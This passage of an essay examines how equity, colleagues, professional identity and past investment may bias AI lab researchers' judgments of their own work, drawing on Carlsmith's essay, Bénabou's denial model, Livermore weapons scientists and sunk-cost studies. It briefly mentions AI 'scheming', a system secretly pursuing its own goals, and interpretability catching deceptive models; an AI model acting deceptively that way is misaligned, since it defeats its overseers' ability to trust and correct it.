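He put a double-digit probability on the technology that companies like Anthropic are building "destroying the entire future of the human species". He thought there was a serious chance that Anthropic would play an important part in such a catastrophe, and that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He did not think the medical and economic benefits currently justified the risk. In his view, the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might do it anyway,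 and a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try. He supported a coordinated halt to its development until people understand far better how to do it safely. He could imagine a time when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

These views are consistent with judging Anthropic net positive, because that judgment compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it, and both are dangerous. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with Anthropic and 21% without it. Anthropic would then lower the risk by one percentage point while taking part in something that may well end in disaster. But if someone's estimate of either figure is off by two points, Anthropic could be raising the risk instead.

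Most of what Carlsmith wrote goes against his new employer's commercial interest, so a wish to please the company or protect his shares cannot explain it. Such a wish could more easily have affected how he weighed Anthropic's good deeds against its effect on the race, a question whose answer nobody can check. Many of his core views on AI risk have some protection from this bias because he published them before he joined, much as some of Babcock's students read the file before they learned their role. His verdict on Anthropic lacks that protection because he published it to explain a decision he had already made.

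Listing the weaknesses in one's own case may also help. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a further experiment with the same lawsuit, in which some participants had to write down the weak points of their side before predicting the award. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,674. Carlsmith's essay contains a long list of this kind, but the participants wrote theirs before committing to a number, and a list written after taking a job may help less.

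### The dispute over his equity

Carlsmith acknowledged that pay could distort his views. He planned to keep his spending and commitments low enough that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose value. In a comment on the essay, Adam Scholl asked why he was taking shares at all. Scholl argued that someone whose job includes judging an AI system's character should make sure they would not lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or release is unsafe. Carlsmith already held shares in other AI-related companies, and Scholl would have preferred that people who assess risk at AI labs avoid those too. But he considered shares in one's own employer a much worse conflict, because staff have far more influence over their own company's value.

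Thomas, an Anthropic employee, didn't think his equity affected his decisions much, and thought the good he could do with the money was worth the conflict of interest. He could not recall ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. If their value were driving his decisions, he would expect to put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He had made a legally binding pledge to give half of the equity to charity, which he found an easy decision.

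Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so Thomas's failure to notice any financial influence is weak evidence that there was none. The experiments support this reply. When Babcock and Loewenstein told participants about self-serving bias before they made their predictions, the participants expected the other side to be biased but did not change their own estimates. In medicine, *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) cites many studies in which financial incentives measurably affected physicians who had reported no such influence. Thomas accepted that outsiders should find the bias plausible, but still thought he had good grounds for his own view.

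His remark about taxes has the same problem. It is evidence that he puts little conscious effort into getting richer, but people can shade their judgments without consciously trying to.

Thomas noted that his colleagues hold far more equity than he does, and that many would give it to causes he supports. He estimated that he would have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned none. If he is right, refusing his own shares would hardly reduce that motive, so giving up equity would be a weaker remedy for bias in people like him. It would also mean that their bias could be larger than their own holdings alone would create. Thomas thought his friends and colleagues distorted his judgment far more than his shares did.

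Another participant thought that anyone whose judgment could be swayed by equity was probably wrong for the job. The reply was that nobody can measure AI risk well enough to make it obvious in a particular case that human survival is at stake. Honourable people can rationalise when the facts are that unclear, which is why societies try to keep people in powerful positions free of extreme conflicts of interest.

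Carlsmith agreed with Scholl that the conflict was real, and added that it could affect employees without distorting their beliefs. An employee might recognize that a decision would be good for the world and bad for shareholders, and still prefer the outcome that benefits shareholders. Refusing equity would greatly reduce both problems, though an employee who wants to keep a cash salary can also be reluctant to make trouble.

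Even so, he decided to accept the equity for now because the sum was too large to turn down lightly. He could donate some of it, and it would also give him security, let him change careers or fund his own projects, and help his family. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were selfish and that he gave them weight. He would keep reviewing the decision and might give up the shares if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed. In a footnote he added that waiting would not keep him neutral, because the prospect of unvested equity already gave him a conflict of interest.

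### Paying risk evaluators in cash

As a general remedy, Scholl had suggested in an earlier post that labs pay only cash to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to release. Labs pay nearly all their staff, including these people, partly in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so anyone whose job is to raise the alarm may lose a great deal of money by doing so.

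The proposal covers only employees who evaluate risk. One reader calculated that applying it to a thousand employees earning $900,000 each, two-thirds of it in equity, would cost a lab another $600 million a year in cash. For 50 risk evaluators at the same pay, it would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic could easily afford either sum, since it raised $81.3 billion from its offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

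Taking cash instead of shares may cost the employee more than it costs the company. Cash can match the value of shares on the day a lab grants them, but not any later rise in their value. Anthropic's offer price was more than 28 times the average exercise price of its staff's options. Evaluators who had chosen cash early on would have given up most of that gain while their colleagues grew rich. If labs don't compensate for this, safety work becomes less attractive than work on making models more capable. Carlsmith raised this problem with paying safety staff less, and thought many strong researchers care about both safety and money.

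Equity can also make a warning more credible. Colleagues may listen more readily to an evaluator who stands to lose as much as they do if a release is cancelled, and may see a specially paid evaluator as an outsider with other loyalties. The reader who raised these objections with Scholl still favoured cash, because the objections hold only if evaluators are honest enough to give a warning that costs them a fortune. A critic of the objections thought a company should act on the evidence, whatever the warning had cost the person who gave it. The reader agreed that companies should do this but did not expect labs to.

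The extra credibility may disappear outside the company. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one participant observed that many people already dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, so they don't realise that such a warning goes against the speaker's interest. The public would find a speaker without shares easier to trust, though one with shares might be more persuasive to colleagues.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity has other limits. A lab would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and staff could no longer move easily in and out of that role. Evaluators who already had shares would have to sell them, and the restrictions after Anthropic's offering slow such sales. A salaried evaluator also still depends on the employer for next year's salary. For that reason, one critic of Anthropic's governance suggested that a member of its alignment team report to the company's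 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors. Ideally, this person would hold no equity and work for the trust, so that Anthropic could not fire them.

Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. This would tie the reward to the right outcome, but the payout would come too late for evaluators to learn anything about their earlier judgments, and someone would have to decide whether the condition had been met.

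Paying in cash rather than equity makes most sense for the few people whose findings can stop a release, because their judgment can move the share price and an error can affect everyone. It would do less to help practitioners in general judge their own work fairly, because most of them cannot stop a release and their jobs would still depend on the work continuing.

### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure is much less demanding, and many fields rely on it, but machine learning long did without it. Hagendorff and Meding searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in only three of the papers. Yet 15% to 20% of the papers whose authors all worked at universities thanked a company, often for funding.

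Disclosure helps only if the listener knows how far to discount what they hear and the speaker doesn't exaggerate to offset the discount. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, estimated its value and were paid for accuracy. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers were paid more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Only some of the participants whose advisers were paid for high estimates learned about this incentive.

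| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate by the person advised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $4. Estimators discounted the advice more than they did without disclosure, but not enough to offset the increase, so their estimates were slightly higher. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned the estimators.

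Later experiments suggest that the harm from disclosure depends on the setting. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found the exaggeration again, and also found that people considered biased advice more acceptable once the listener knew of the conflict. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found no such effect. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah and colleagues, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because ignoring it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from somebody else or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, and those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down.

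Readers of a lab employee's essay are more like the people who could decide in private, since they don't have to face the author, but they have trouble knowing how much to discount the essay. They can usually guess that the author holds equity, but not how much or how much of it has vested. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Scholl guessed that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from a pause in AI development, and asked him whether he planned to do anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not intend to sell all her equity, that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights. On another occasion he edited a post to state explicitly that she held equity in Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not give the amount, which he thought readers did not need. He also said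 that he did not mean to deny that the conflict was affecting his views.

Knowing the size of each speaker's stake would help readers compare speakers, but to decide how much to discount what a speaker says, readers would also need to know how the size of a stake affects whether people judge their own work good or harmful. Changes in Anthropic's share price could help researchers measure this. Employees who do the same job but joined a year apart can hold very different fortunes, largely because of when they were hired. A confidential survey could ask employees to estimate their work's effect and report the value of their holdings, then repeat the questions after a sharp rise or fall in the price. If estimates rose with holdings among otherwise similar staff, and moved when the price did, that would be fairly direct evidence that money was changing their beliefs.

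## Professional identity and the views of colleagues

Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee, thought his friends and colleagues distorted his judgment more than his shares did. He also thought it was distorted by having a stable and prestigious job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings, and the appeal of being in the know. Paying him in cash instead of shares would remove none of these pressures, and there are better reasons than his introspection to take them seriously.

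### Beliefs about oneself as assets

*Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, treats people's beliefs about themselves as assets that they build up and protect. In its model, people want to think well of their own values but have no lasting, direct knowledge of them, so they infer their values from their past actions, much as they would judge somebody else. Suppose Ruth, the interpretability researcher, gave up a comfortable university post to protect people from dangerous AI. That choice is part of her evidence that she is caring and sensible. If she concludes that the work does harm, she loses some of that evidence, even if her salary stays the same.

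The model also explains why people avoid some questions. Someone who works out how much money they would accept to betray a friend has already learned something unflattering about themselves, so refusing to work it out protects people's belief in their own loyalty. A researcher might avoid estimating the harm their job does for a similar reason.

Experiments suggest that people treat information about themselves differently from other information. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes two studies that repeatedly gave participants accurate information about how their IQ compared with others'. Participants adjusted their beliefs less after bad news than after good, and some paid to avoid learning their exact score. Both effects disappeared when experimenters assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect on the person. Mayraz's study of farmers and bakers showed that money can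 bias beliefs without any threat to identity, and the IQ studies suggest that identity also has an effect of its own.

Many safety researchers chose the field to do good, so identity probably matters more to them than to colleagues who came for the engineering. Giving away their equity would not reduce this personal stake. But identity can also favour accuracy. Someone who takes pride in facing unwelcome facts loses less by admitting a mistake, particularly among colleagues who admire people for changing their minds.

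### How denial spreads

Bénabou's 2013 model concerns groups. It gives the conditions under which one person's refusal to face bad news makes other people more likely to refuse as well. The members of an organisation share a project, and each decides whether to work on it, at a personal cost *c*. Each later receives

*θ* × [*α* × own effort + (1 − *α*) × average effort of the others],

where effort is 1 for working and 0 for not working. The project's value is *θ*, which is positive if the project is sound and may be negative if it is not. The share *α* of a member's result depends on their own effort, and the rest depends on their colleagues.

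Before deciding, all members see the same news about the project, which is good with probability *q*. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop working, or deny it, come to remember it as good news and keep working. Members feel hope or dread while they wait for the result, and the weight *s* sets how much these feelings matter to them. Denial gives a member hope but leads to wasted effort and whatever harm that effort does.

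Suppose the news is good nine times out of ten, a sound project is worth 10 and an unsound one −10, effort costs 2, *α* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.4. This time the news is bad. One member's payoff depends on what the others do:

| | Others face the news | Others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Member faces it | 0 | −9.8 |
| Member denies it | −1 | −8.8 |

If everyone accepts the news, nobody works and nobody loses anything. A lone denier would lose 2 through effort and later 3 through the harm their work did. Hoping for 10 in the meantime would be worth only 4 to them, so denial would leave them worse off.

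If the others deny the news, a lone realist eventually loses 7 from their work and another 2.8 from dreading that loss. Someone who joins them in denial eventually loses 10, plus 2 for effort, but has a hope worth 3.2 instead of the dread. The hope would be worth 4, but habitual deniers know they may be fooling themselves, so they are only 90% sure that the project is sound. Denial is now the better choice for the individual, with a total loss of 8.8 rather than 9.8, although everyone would be better off if they all faced the news.

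Denial is contagious in this way only if *θ* is negative after bad news, so that colleagues who carry on regardless make the truth worse to face. If *θ* stays positive, their misplaced effort still helps, the bad news is easier to accept and denial limits itself. For realism and denial each to be able to sustain itself, the harm from other people's denial must also be large enough:

(1 − *q*)(*θ*<sub>good</sub> − *θ*<sub>bad</sub>) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*<sub>bad</sub>).

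In the example, 2 is less than 7, and both outcomes are possible as long as *s* is between a third and a half. Someone working alone on a project with the same stakes would lose 8 by denying the news, so they would accept it.

Bénabou's model predicts more denial where people share a fate and cannot easily escape it. Specialised skills, reputations and company pensions all tie people to the group. Bénabou notes that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and that most never sold, though they could have at nearly any point. He extends the argument to problems such as global warming, which no individual can escape. Dangerous AI may be another such problem, since resigning would not protect a researcher from a catastrophe that former colleagues cause.

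Denial also tends to spread from managers to workers. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's mistakes, while a worker's misplaced enthusiasm does the manager little harm, so workers have more reason to adopt their manager's way of handling bad news than managers have to adopt theirs. At a frontier lab, where a few leaders decide what to train and release, the model would predict that staff take their optimism or alarm largely from those leaders.

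All this is theory, and Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated reasoning across a whole firm or market. He relied on case studies and official inquiries, such as the one into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. One finding he cites suggests that insiders believed their own industry's claims. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than were property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. The finding doesn't show that the managers got this belief from one another.

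### The weapons scientists at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied a group of this kind. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, where scientists at a government laboratory designed nuclear weapons. He had no security clearance and could go no further into the laboratory than the cafeteria, so he interviewed staff at length, shared houses with them, attended their churches and joined their sports teams. He published a book about them, *Nuclear Rites*, in 1996.

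Gusterson recalls in his talk *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?* that more of the weapons scientists he met were liberal than conservative, though he had expected right-wing Republicans. Some had protested against the Vietnam War. When explaining why they had taken the job, they talked a lot about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment, and little about politics. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* also lists good funding without the grant proposals and tenure battles of a university as an attraction.

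Yet people who had arrived with such different politics defended the work on the same moral grounds. They believed that nuclear weapons prevented wars and that nobody would ever use them. In a 2008 interview, Gusterson told Helen Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner, about a scientist who thought it would be immoral to work on conventional weapons because armies do use them.

*Nuclear Rites* attributes much of this agreement to life at the laboratory. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, Gusterson argues that the laboratory shaped recruits' fears and excitements as well as their beliefs. Secrecy set them apart as an elite and made them loyal to one another, according to an extract in the group's *Working with Secrets*. Bomb tests also contributed to the agreement. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) summarises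 his argument that each technical success made the scientists more confident that people could control the weapons, and that this confidence carried over to the politics of using them. Livermore's churches adapted too, and Yee (1998), in a review of *Nuclear Rites*, notes that they took a very different position on the laboratory from their national organisations.

Argument seems to have played a small part. One scientist after another told Gusterson that he was lucky to have found someone who thought about the ethics of the work, because their colleagues did not. The laboratory gave them no place to discuss it, so each could take the others' silence for a lack of doubt. They also had gaps in their knowledge of the case against their work. Gusterson found that most laboratory staff did not know that the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to the arms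 race. When one warhead designer told him he was wrong about this, Gusterson mailed him a copy of the treaty.

The study is limited evidence that the laboratory changed anyone's mind. Gusterson began with an acquaintance's father, who referred him to five colleagues, and he met many others through similar referrals. He could not measure what people had believed before they arrived, and anyone who found the work repugnant would have been unlikely to apply. The scientists may also have been right about deterrence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though critics can attribute that to luck.

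### AI researchers who expect harm and keep building

The journalist Jasmine Sun has studied frontier labs in a similar way. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours about her hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers, some friends and some strangers. She asked each what an ordinary 17-year-old should do to prepare for the future. Almost all had no idea, and many thought there would be few jobs left.

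80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) summarises several reasons why they carry on. Many think that cured diseases and great wealth would justify the harm along the way. Many also think that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, and that working at the frontier is the best way to influence how it turns out. Some want to secure a stake for themselves and their families before the disruption comes. Sun gives no numbers, and readers cannot check anonymous conversations, so her account shows that these motives exist but not how common each is.

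The researchers she interviewed bring up the dangers themselves, so simple denial doesn't explain their views. The Livermore scientists thought the disaster would not happen, whereas many AI researchers think it might and defend their work by arguing that staying out would not prevent it. If motivated reasoning affects them, it more likely affects their view of their own contribution, which is much harder to check than the danger.

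Different circles approve of different views about AI risk. Sun reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley and that it discourages young people from choosing safety work. Within the AI safety community, it is respectable to be alarmed about AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers, funders and lab staff in a few cities are often friends, housemates or couples. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024, and it is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI. These ties let people share results quickly, but they also mean that a researcher who decides the work is harmful may have to tell their partner, their friends and the people who pay for their next project.

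Transformer quotes researchers who worry that the tight-knit AI safety community reads too much into evidence of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. This bias would make safety researchers too pessimistic about AI, but it would also make their own work seem more valuable, since safety research matters more if AI is dangerous. Pessimism about AI is therefore not proof that someone judges their own work impartially.

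The article also has an example of leaders' influence on researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Bénabou's model would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if the leaders had spotted a promising subject early.

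### The less responsible competitor

The argument that someone less responsible would otherwise build AI has a precedent at Livermore, where most of the scientists thought Western countries were stable and rational enough to have the bomb but countries such as Iran and North Korea were not. Carlsmith considers this argument the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence, though he adds that people can easily misuse the argument.

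The argument can be sound. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a careless lab leads and 20% if a careful one does. Without the careful lab, the careless one is sure to lead. With it, each has an even chance, so the average risk falls to 25%. But suppose competition also makes both labs hurry, adding six percentage points to the risk whichever one leads. The average becomes 31%, so the careful lab has raised the risk even though it is more careful than its rival. Staff who rely on the argument therefore have to show that the rival would develop the technology about as soon without them, that it would behave worse, and that their own presence doesn't speed the rival up too much.

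How people respond to changes in these facts would help show whether they are making a comparison or an excuse. Someone making a comparison can name the rival, estimate how far behind it is and say what it would do worse. They should also become less sure of the argument if the rival falls a year behind or adopts the same precautions. Someone making an excuse will keep the argument whatever changes, treating a close rival as a reason to hurry and a distant one as a reason to protect the lead. Researchers could ask lab staff every few months how far behind their rivals are and how much good their own lab does, then check whether the answers change together.

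Staff at several labs may each believe that their own lab is the responsible one. A researcher could ask them to rank descriptions of each company's safety practices, first without the companies' names and then with them. If staff from different labs agree on the ranking when the names are hidden but favour their own employer when the names are shown, loyalty is affecting their judgment.

People who build only because others will should also welcome a verifiable agreement that stops everyone. Livermore faced a partial test of this when the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and signed a test-ban treaty with Britain, France, Russia and China in 1996. The weapons laboratories disliked the ban but, according to Gusterson, accepted it in return for more money for simulations than they had received for testing. They said they worried that old warheads might fail and that young designers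 needed practice. Those worries may have been genuine, so their reluctance doesn't prove that the foreign threat was an excuse. They also took it as common sense that there was no going back from nuclear weapons, although South Africa dismantled its bombs and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the ones they inherited.

### Learning from informed colleagues

People who come to share their colleagues' views may simply be learning. Lab staff see unreleased models, failed experiments and internal disputes that outsiders don't, and a newcomer who comes to think better of the lab's work may have found that this evidence supports it. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people of many views, but he declined to rule out that what he learned at Anthropic would bring his views closer to those of its staff. That seems reasonable, since someone who refused to be persuaded by well-informed people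 would keep many mistaken beliefs.

Bénabou deliberately left private information out of his model to show that denial can spread without it, so we can't use the model to tell how much of the agreement inside a real lab comes from learning. One clue is what the colleagues know. Interpretability researchers know better than outsiders whether a technique catches a deceptive model, so a newcomer who changes their mind about that has probably learned something. But they have no special knowledge of how much their lab speeds up its rivals, so a newcomer who becomes more relaxed about the race after a year, and can't name a fact that changed their mind, has more reason to distrust the change.

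Labs could measure colleagues' influence by recording new employees' estimates before they start and again a year later. If vacancies rather than opinions decided which team each person joined, any drift towards teammates' views would show the teammates' influence. Labs would need a further step to separate learning from conformity, such as giving informed outsiders the same evidence under a confidentiality agreement and seeing whether their estimates change as much.

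### Contact with dissenters

If colleagues can distort a judgment, contact with people who disagree might correct it. In Bénabou's model, groups often reject dissenters because, once members have put in their effort, a reminder of the bad news only spoils their hope. But if members know in advance that they will probably be reminded, denial is less attractive from the start. In the numerical example, a member who denies the news, does the work and then has to face the truth ends up with −16, compared with −9.8 for facing it at once. A chance of about 15% of having to face the truth later is enough to make denial the worse choice, even when everyone else is in denial. Bénabou therefore favours whistle-blower protections, free speech guarantees and devil's advocates, provided that organisations set them up before anyone knows what the bad news will be.

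Experiments give less support to simply hearing the other side. Listening to opponents did not bring Schwardmann's debaters closer together, but listing the weak points of their own side did help Babcock and Loewenstein's participants. People may benefit more from making the opposing argument themselves, before settling on an answer, than from listening to someone else make it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. The devil's advocate tended to make people look for more reasons to support their first view. A lab may therefore gain less from assigning an employee to argue against a release than from hiring someone who opposes it.

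Long contact hasn't produced agreement about AI risk either. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 experts and skilled forecasters for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find the sources of their disagreement, but neither moved much towards the other. They did identify questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change some of their minds. The study concerned the danger from AI rather than the value of participants' own work, where they would have had more to lose by changing their minds.

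Contact can also change the dissenter. Gusterson was an anti-nuclear activist when he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school. The scientist impressed him so much that his views began to soften, and three years later he moved to Livermore. He still told Caldicott in 2008 that Russia and the United States were by far the largest violators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so his opinion of the scientists had probably changed more than his opinion of the weapons. A critic who works closely with an AI lab for years may also come to like its staff, so a lab that relies on outside critics would need to bring in new ones from time to time.

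## Years already invested

A practitioner who has spent ten years on a method has earlier work to defend, unlike a critic whom a lab brings in from outside. Those years can influence the practitioner in two ways. In the sunk cost effect, people continue something because they have already spent time or money on it, even though they cannot recover it. In dissonance reduction, people revise a belief so that what they have already done looks sensible or right.

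The sunk cost fallacy can keep researchers in a job, but only dissonance reduction distorts their judgment of whether the work does good or harm. Suppose Ruth thinks her interpretability work does slightly more harm than good, but she stays because she can't bear to waste the eight years she has spent on it. That is a bad reason to stay, since those years are gone whether or not she leaves (unlike unvested equity, which she would lose by leaving). She can still answer accurately, though, if someone asks what the work does. If she has instead persuaded herself that the work is good, because otherwise the eight years would look like a mistake, her answer is biased and she doesn't know it.

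### Carrying on because of past costs

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, ran an experiment at a university theatre's ticket office. Sixty people who had come to buy $15 season tickets were randomly assigned to pay full price, get $2 off or get $7 off. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while both discounted groups used about 3.3. Everyone had been willing to pay $15 for the same plays, so the difference seems to have come from how much they had already paid. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed significantly.

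The effect is reliable when people imagine a choice. For *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues asked 6,344 people in 36 samples how likely they would be to attend a football game on a freezing day. People who imagined having paid for their ticket were about a quarter of a standard deviation more willing to go than people who imagined getting it free.

Tests of real behaviour have found less support for the sunk-cost effect. In *Tuition Fees and Sunk-Cost Effects* (2016), Nadine Ketel and colleagues gave random discounts to students who had signed up for extra tutorials, and found little sign overall that those who paid more attended more. In *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010), Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro varied what households in Zambia paid for a water disinfectant, and found that the amount paid had no clear effect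 on whether they used it. Results from such small payments may not apply to careers, but the evidence gives no reason to assume that past investment alone keeps many people in a job they think is harmful.

### Making the past look right

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) comes closer to testing self-justification. Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division would get $10 million for research, and the rest learned that an earlier officer had made the choice. Staw then showed all the students figures in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

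Students who had made the first choice and then seen it fail gave the division they had chosen about $13 million. The other three groups gave about $8 million to $9.5 million. The company had already spent the same $10 million in every case, so the sunk money can't explain why responsibility made a difference. Lasting faith in the chosen division can't explain it either, because that should have produced a similar gap after good news, but that gap was small. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled more than three decades of such research and found that people responsible for the original decision tended to commit more to it.

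Staw measured how people allocated money, though, and a student could have funded the failing division to save face without thinking any better of it. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills measured opinions in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). They told 63 women they could join a discussion group. Some first had to read obscene words aloud to the experimenter, while others had a milder test or none. All then heard the same dull discussion, and those who had taken the embarrassing test rated it most highly.

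The usual explanation comes from Leon Festinger, who argued in 1957 that a clash between actions and beliefs is unpleasant, so people often change the belief. If he was right, people who freely choose to argue for something they reject should change their minds more than people who have no choice. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis et al., 2024) tested this on 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Having a choice made no significant difference, but participants who wrote an essay against their own view ended up more favourable to the essay's conclusion than participants who wrote about something neutral.

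This weakens dissonance theory more than it weakens the worry about practitioners. Dissonance may not be the cause, but people still moved towards the position they argued for, as Schwardmann's debaters did. A researcher with 30 papers has argued in 30 introductions that the work matters, and again in the grant proposals that funded it.

### Workers who choose to believe a job is safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modeled this process in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, that they have some control over their beliefs (for instance by choosing what to read), and that beliefs tend to persist once adopted.

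In the model, workers take a dangerous job before any safety equipment exists. Later, equipment that prevents accidents goes on sale. Let *q* be the true chance of an accident, *A* the cost of one and *S* the price of the equipment. The equipment is worth buying because *qA* is greater than *S*. A worker who believes the chance is *p* suffers fear of *Fp*/*q*, where *F* is the fear a worker with an accurate belief feels. Believing the job is safe removes the fear. But a worker buys the equipment only if *pA* is at least *S*, so one who has come to believe the chance is zero won't buy it.

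The most comfortable belief that still leads to a purchase is *p* = *S*/*A*. Workers who hold it pay for the equipment and feel some fear, while workers who deny the danger bear the accidents. Denial is therefore cheaper for the worker when

*qA* < *S* + *F* × *S*/(*qA*).

Suppose the chance of an accident is 10%, an accident costs 100, and the equipment costs 6. Denial costs the worker 10 on average. If *F* is 5, facing enough of the danger to buy the equipment costs 6 + 3 = 9, so the worker faces it. If *F* is 8, facing that much danger and buying the equipment costs 6 + 4.8 = 10.8, so the worker prefers to believe that the job is safe.

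Someone who chose a career in alignment in 2018 was in a similar position. They committed before anyone could know much about the work's effects, and they had spent years wanting the work to be good by the time they got the evidence and the chance to switch to something less harmful. In the model, workers know the true risk when they take the job and adopt the comfortable belief afterwards. So an estimate that a researcher wrote down before joining is better evidence than one they give after ten years, unless they can name what they have learned since.

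Researchers also have less reason than the workers to stay realistic. An accident injures the worker, but if research does harm, nearly all of it falls on other people. In the example, a worker who felt only half the cost of an accident would lose 5 by denying the danger and at least 6 by buying the equipment, so they would deny it however little the fear troubled them. A researcher who cares a great deal about strangers has more reason to be realistic, but is also likely to suffer more from the thought of having harmed them.

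Akerlof and Dickens show that a law requiring the equipment can leave workers better off. Workers can then believe whatever they like and still be protected, at a total cost of 6 instead of 9 or 10. The law works because it applies whatever they have come to believe by the time they need the equipment.

### Skill as a reason to stay

Years of work also give a researcher skill, which is a sound reason to continue. Suppose Ruth can do four times as much work in interpretability as a newcomer, but would be a newcomer herself in another field. Even if each unit of work in the other field did twice as much good, she would do half as much good by switching, so she should stay for now. An observer who saw only that she stayed could easily mistake this for a sunk cost effect.

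But skill increases the work's effect, whether good or bad. If interpretability work does harm, Ruth does four times as much harm as a newcomer, and her expertise is a reason to leave. "I'm good at this, and it would take me years to get as good at anything else" can therefore help someone choose between two useful jobs, but it isn't evidence that either job is useful.

Expertise could also keep a whole field on its current course. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.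 Many came from people new to the field.

Few of the stars had been in a position to block rivals' grants or papers, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mainly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own field. The study doesn't show that the stars were wrong, or that they would have refused to change their minds. Other evidence suggests that long service does little to stop scientists from changing their minds. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found that age explained less than 10% of the variation in how quickly British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

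### Christiano on human feedback

Paul Christiano, who led the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models, published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He argued that the work had done good. In his view, others would have adopted the method anyway, and solving present problems prepares researchers for harder ones. He added that few people will listen to a warning about the method's flaws if nobody has tried it, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use much of the same machinery.

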